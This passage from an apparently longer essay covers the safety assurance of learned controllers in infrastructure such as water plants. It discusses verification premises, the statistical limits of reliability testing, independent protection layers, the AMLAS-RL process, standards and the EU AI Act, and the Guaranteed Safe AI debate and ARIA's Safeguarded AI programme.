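| 5. The controller knows the plant's state | Calibration records, sensors of different types, a starting set that allows for sensor error | The proof starts from the wrong place |
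| 6. The backup works and is independent | Regular trials on the plant, separate sensors, power and valves | One fault can disable both the controller and its backup |
| 7. Changes trigger re-verification | A log of changes, rules that withdraw the certificate, runtime monitoring | The operator relies on a proof about a plant that no longer exists |

The conclusion depends on all seven premises, so more evidence for one can't make up for another being false. A verifier that can handle 500 steps instead of 50 doesn't help an operator whose level sensor has drifted.

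The completeness of the constraints is the hardest of these to support, because nobody can observe a hazard that everyone has overlooked. The usual way to look for hazards is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the plant part by part and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow were too high, too low or reversed. The result depends on who is on the team. If a second team independently produces the same list, that is fairly good evidence that the list is complete, though both teams may have learned from the same accidents and missed the same hazards.

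Re-verification is easier to arrange but easy to neglect. Retraining the controller obviously requires a new proof. Replacing a pump, updating the software library that does the arithmetic, or connecting a new housing estate to the water supply may require one too, and the people who make those changes may not know the proof exists. An expiry date helps because it requires re-verification even if nobody notices that a change has made it necessary. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes deploying an AI system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or the operation moves to a safe mode.

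In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) goes further and objects to training first and verifying afterwards. He proposes verifying continuously instead, comparing the learned model with the environment and tracking how far to trust each guarantee. In his example, a warehouse robot trained in the main corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the model's training data doesn't include the forklifts there. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has data on it. This is a research proposal without experiments, and one of its proposed responses to falling confidence, exploring to collect more data, would not suit a water company. A plant operator would want to hand over to the backup.

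### Failure rates that testing cannot show

An operator might try to show that the controller is safe by testing it for long enough, instead of relying on the premises. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, each level sets a limit on dangerous failures per hour. The zero-failure bound then gives how long the controller would have to run without a dangerous failure to demonstrate, at 95 per cent confidence, that it meets the limit.

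| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than $10^{-5}$ | 34 years |
| 2 | Fewer than $10^{-6}$ | 340 years |
| 3 | Fewer than $10^{-7}$ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | Fewer than $10^{-8}$ | 34,000 years |

The strictest level takes about $3 \times 10^8$ hours of testing. Even the least strict level takes longer than most control systems stay in service, unless the testing can be split across several identical plants.

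Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for its first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough to make it practical. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini give data from a military-style command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program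 less.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that testing can rule this out only by running the program for a long time again. The problem is worse for a learned controller because retraining can change every decision at once.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception that matters for infrastructure. Testing might be feasible for a system that receives few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time. At a tenth of a second per test, their 1.14 million years of testing fall to 32 years for a system with one input an hour and to 16 days for one with an input a month. A pump controller that acts every five minutes makes 3.6 billion decisions in $3 \times 10^8$ hours, and a thousand processors could simulate that many in about four days at the same speed. Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually need more computing per input, and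 that someone has to decide whether each answer was correct. The larger difficulty for a plant is that the simulator would have to produce storms, blockages and worn valves as often as they really occur, including combinations that occur once in 10,000 years.

IEC 61508 doesn't resolve this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the strictest level, while another part acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

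### Combining proof, tests and judgement

The natural reply is that nobody relies on tests alone. Engineers also have a proof, a development history and experience with similar plants. A short calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose they believe with probability $p$ that all seven premises hold, in which case the controller never causes an accident. If a premise is false, accidents occur at some unknown rate. After $T$ hours of representative running without an accident, the expected accident rate per hour is at most

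$$\frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{1}{eT}, \qquad e \approx 2.718.$$

A high accident rate would probably have caused an accident during the test, and a very low one does little harm. The worst case is in between, at one accident per $T$ hours, which gives the factor $1/(eT)$.

A test of 30,000 hours, or about three and a half years, by itself bounds the rate at 1 in 10,000 hours with 95 per cent confidence. If the engineers were already 90 per cent sure of the premises, the expected rate is at most 1.4 in a million hours. If they were 99 per cent sure, it is at most about 1.2 in 10 million. These are large gains, even allowing for the difference between an expected rate and a confidence bound. But to reach $10^{-8}$, the engineers would have to be 99.92 per cent sure, before the test, that all seven premises hold. They could be wrong in only about one of every 1,200 such judgements, and I don't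 see how a team could justify that figure for a claim like "we have thought of every hazard".

This agrees with Littlewood and Strigini, who found that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can validate, but not by enough to solve the problem. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest". Both papers are decades old, and AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. That doesn't change the calculation much, because most of the doubt is about the premises, not the mathematics.

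### A protection layer that ignores the controller

Engineers usually design the system so that they don't need such a figure for the complicated part. *Design for Validation*, a paper on flight-critical computers, states the principle that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. For a plant with a learned controller, this means adding a simple protection layer whose behaviour engineers can establish without knowing anything about the network.

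For the tank that overflows above 90, the layer could be a float switch at level 85, wired to an emergency valve that shuts off all inflow within one step. If the inlet pipe cannot deliver more than 5 per cent of the tank's capacity per step, the water stops at or below 90 no matter what the learned controller does. The proof only adds 5 to 85 and requires no model of the controller. It depends on the height of the switch, the closing time of the valve and the capacity of the pipe, all of which an inspector can measure. The drawback is that the controller can no longer use the top of the tank.

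Engineers judge a layer like this by its probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that it fails when the plant needs it. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process industries, says that engineers may not assume fewer than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures an hour for a control system that was not built to the standard. If the float switch and valve fail on at most one demand in 1,000, the combined rate is

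$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-8} \text{ per hour.}$$

Engineers can then meet the strictest target by supporting two claims that are practical to investigate. Ten similar plants could support the claim about the controller by running for about three and a half years without a dangerous failure. Supporting the claim about the switch and valve by testing takes 2,995 successful demands, or about three weeks at ten minutes each. Engineers would also use failure records for that make of switch and valve, because a new valve has no time to corrode during a three-week test.

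The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose one controller failure in 100 comes from a power cut that also disables the emergency valve. The layer then fails on more than 1 per cent of demands, and the combined rate is eleven times the target. A spring that closes the valve when the power fails would remove this dependence, but a float switch that sends its signal through the learned controller's computer would introduce another.

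With such a layer in place, preventing an overflow no longer depends on the N-step proof. The proof instead helps avoid unnecessary shutdowns, which cost money and may leave people without water. Proving that the controller never takes the level above 85 would show that it never triggers the valve under the conditions the proof covers. A mistake in that proof would lead to a shutdown rather than an accident, so this is a much safer way to try out a new technology.

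Some plants, such as power grids, cannot safely shut down, and there may be no simple sensor that could detect slow damage to a membrane and trigger a shutdown. In these cases, the safety argument depends far more on the seven premises.

### AMLAS-RL

Someone has to gather all this evidence in a sensible order. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, describe a process for doing so called AMLAS-RL. It adapts AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning, which assumes a fixed training set. A reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting, so AMLAS-RL replaces the datasets with plans for training and testing. It has six stages:

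1. Define the system, its surroundings and the safety requirements for the learned part.
2. Translate those requirements into a form that developers can work with.
3. Decide what data or simulator the training needs, and write separate plans for training, internal tests and verification.
4. Train the controller and run the internal tests.
5. Have an independent team verify the result.
6. Test the controller inside the complete system and log its errors.

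Each stage produces part of the written argument and its evidence, and if any stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. The developers can't see the verification plan while they work, so they can't tune the controller to pass it. But they learn something from a failure, so the verifiers should probably change their tests before the next attempt.

The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out in at least 60 per cent of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10 per cent of missions, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The developers ran 1,000 missions, and the controller appeared to pass. The independent team then ran 500 ordinary missions, 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, and a probabilistic model check based on 5,000 further runs.

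| Check | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Ordinary missions | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model check | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two of its three requirements near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage. The model check did not reveal the problem because it averaged over all starting positions. A team that had stopped after the ordinary tests would have approved the controller.

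The example also shows that a good process doesn't guarantee good evidence. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the team compared it with an average. Some missions must have exceeded the limit when the average was 23.5, and some may have even when it was 15.9. The success rates are also uncertain. With 602 successes in 1,000 missions, the developers could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was above about 58 per cent. A vehicle with a true success rate of 60 per cent would score 57.6 per cent or lower in about a quarter of such 250-mission tests.

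The formulas also contain a more basic error. The paper uses code 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but its formal requirements swap them. As printed, they require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions and success in at most 10 per cent. The reported results make sense, so the software presumably used the right codes. But a verifier would have checked the printed version without reporting an error, which is a good reason to have a second person read the specification.

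The vehicle exists only in a simulator, and Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator reproduces the vehicle's world perfectly, so the example doesn't test whether the model covers the behavior of a real machine. They plan a trial with a physical robot. The requirements are also very loose for infrastructure, where nobody would accept a collision in one mission out of ten.

### Standards and law

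IEC 61508 predates modern neural networks. Its 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the three stricter levels and otherwise barely covers AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, fills part of the gap. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop safety functions, and ordinary safety functions, such as the float switch, that protect equipment under AI control. It also sorts AI technologies into those to which engineers can apply existing safety standards, those that require additional methods as well, and those for which no adequate method exists.

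TR 5469 is a technical report that gives information but sets no requirements, so suppliers can't comply with it as they can with IEC 61508. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts, with requirements, guidance and worked examples.

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The maker must then manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the digital omnibus amendments postpone them to 2 December 2027.

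The Act doesn't make clear which controllers it covers. It defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A learned controller that could flood a street seems to meet the second condition. But the Act's preamble describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it and are not necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. On that reading, a learned filter that blocks dangerous actions is a safety component, while the learned controller that proposes them may not be.

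The Act requires makers to test against thresholds they set in advance, but it doesn't require a formal proof or a particular failure rate. For infrastructure, makers normally assess their own compliance, without an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after release, changes the maker planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. A maker could therefore retrain a controller every night without a new legal assessment, although each retraining would invalidate an N-step proof. An operator who wants the proof kept current will have to require this in the contract.

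### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want mathematical guarantees to play a much larger part than current law requires. They argue that an AI system in a safety-critical role should carry a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. These correspond to the dynamics model, the constraints and the verifier of an N-step check. They compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

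They grade each of the three parts on its own scale. A verifier that gives a sound bound on the probability of failure reaches level 9 out of 10. A world model that is a trained black box reaches level 1 out of 5, and one that human experts have fully audited reaches level 3. The 80-step lane-following proof of Wu and colleagues therefore combines a verifier near the top of its scale with a world model near the bottom, a mismatch that a long horizon can easily hide.

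The best argument for formal guarantees in critical infrastructure is that they help regulators challenge a developer's assumptions. Every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world. A developer can leave them out of a test report, but must write them down to give a formal guarantee.

Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build adequate models of the physical world. On this view, proofs about AI systems will apply at best to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of reality, and only for short periods. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, whose engineers verified the landing computer's software but proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

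Nora Ammann, who contributed to the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, quotes and answers these objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model need not be exact to be sound, and that short horizons are enough if the verifier shows at each step that a backup controller can still recover the plant. Cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular program, although the hardware must also be trustworthy. She concedes that the approach suits areas with solid science and no dominant chaotic behaviour, such as the control of electrical grids, but not chatbots.

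For a bounded industrial plant, I think Ammann's argument is stronger than Dickson's. Dickson's hardest cases are dangerous DNA and misinformation, where a model would have to include human bodies or minds, while a model of the tank needs to include only water, a pipe and a valve. But a sound model must also be tight enough to prove something, and an error band that safely contains the behaviour of a whole power grid might be too wide for any controller to pass. Ammann's example of successful modelling, a robot that plays table tennis, has no certified error bound, as the reply acknowledges. The dispute is about how many plants resemble the tank, and there are too few demonstrations so far to settle it.

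In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to develop formally verified software, but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. One objection is that a world restricted to such tools could not compete with generally capable AI. This objection matters less to a water company, which only needs its controller to run pumps.

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international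 agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof.

According to the new plan, a conventional proof may not always be feasible for something like a neural network controlling a power grid. The plan favours neural certificates, which are trained functions similar to the one that Mandal and colleagues used for spacecraft docking. AI agents may need an enormous search to find a certificate, but nobody has to trust them, because a small trusted program can check the result. This makes the soundness of the verifier easier to defend, but not the other premises. Ammann acknowledges this, noting that as proofs become plentiful, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. The programme therefore also funds tools that show reviewers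 counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

Cybersecurity comes first among the applications. The plan cites an American military research programme in which formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. This order makes sense even for people who care mainly about physical plants, because the gap between model and reality is also smallest in software. Verified software would protect a controller from an attacker who tries to replace its program, but not from one who tampers with a sensor.

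The programme plans to move on to energy, transport and industrial processes as its tools mature. For automated control, the plan describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with one certificate covering how all three behave together. The programme ends in late 2027, and in May 2026 it still had money to allocate for applications.
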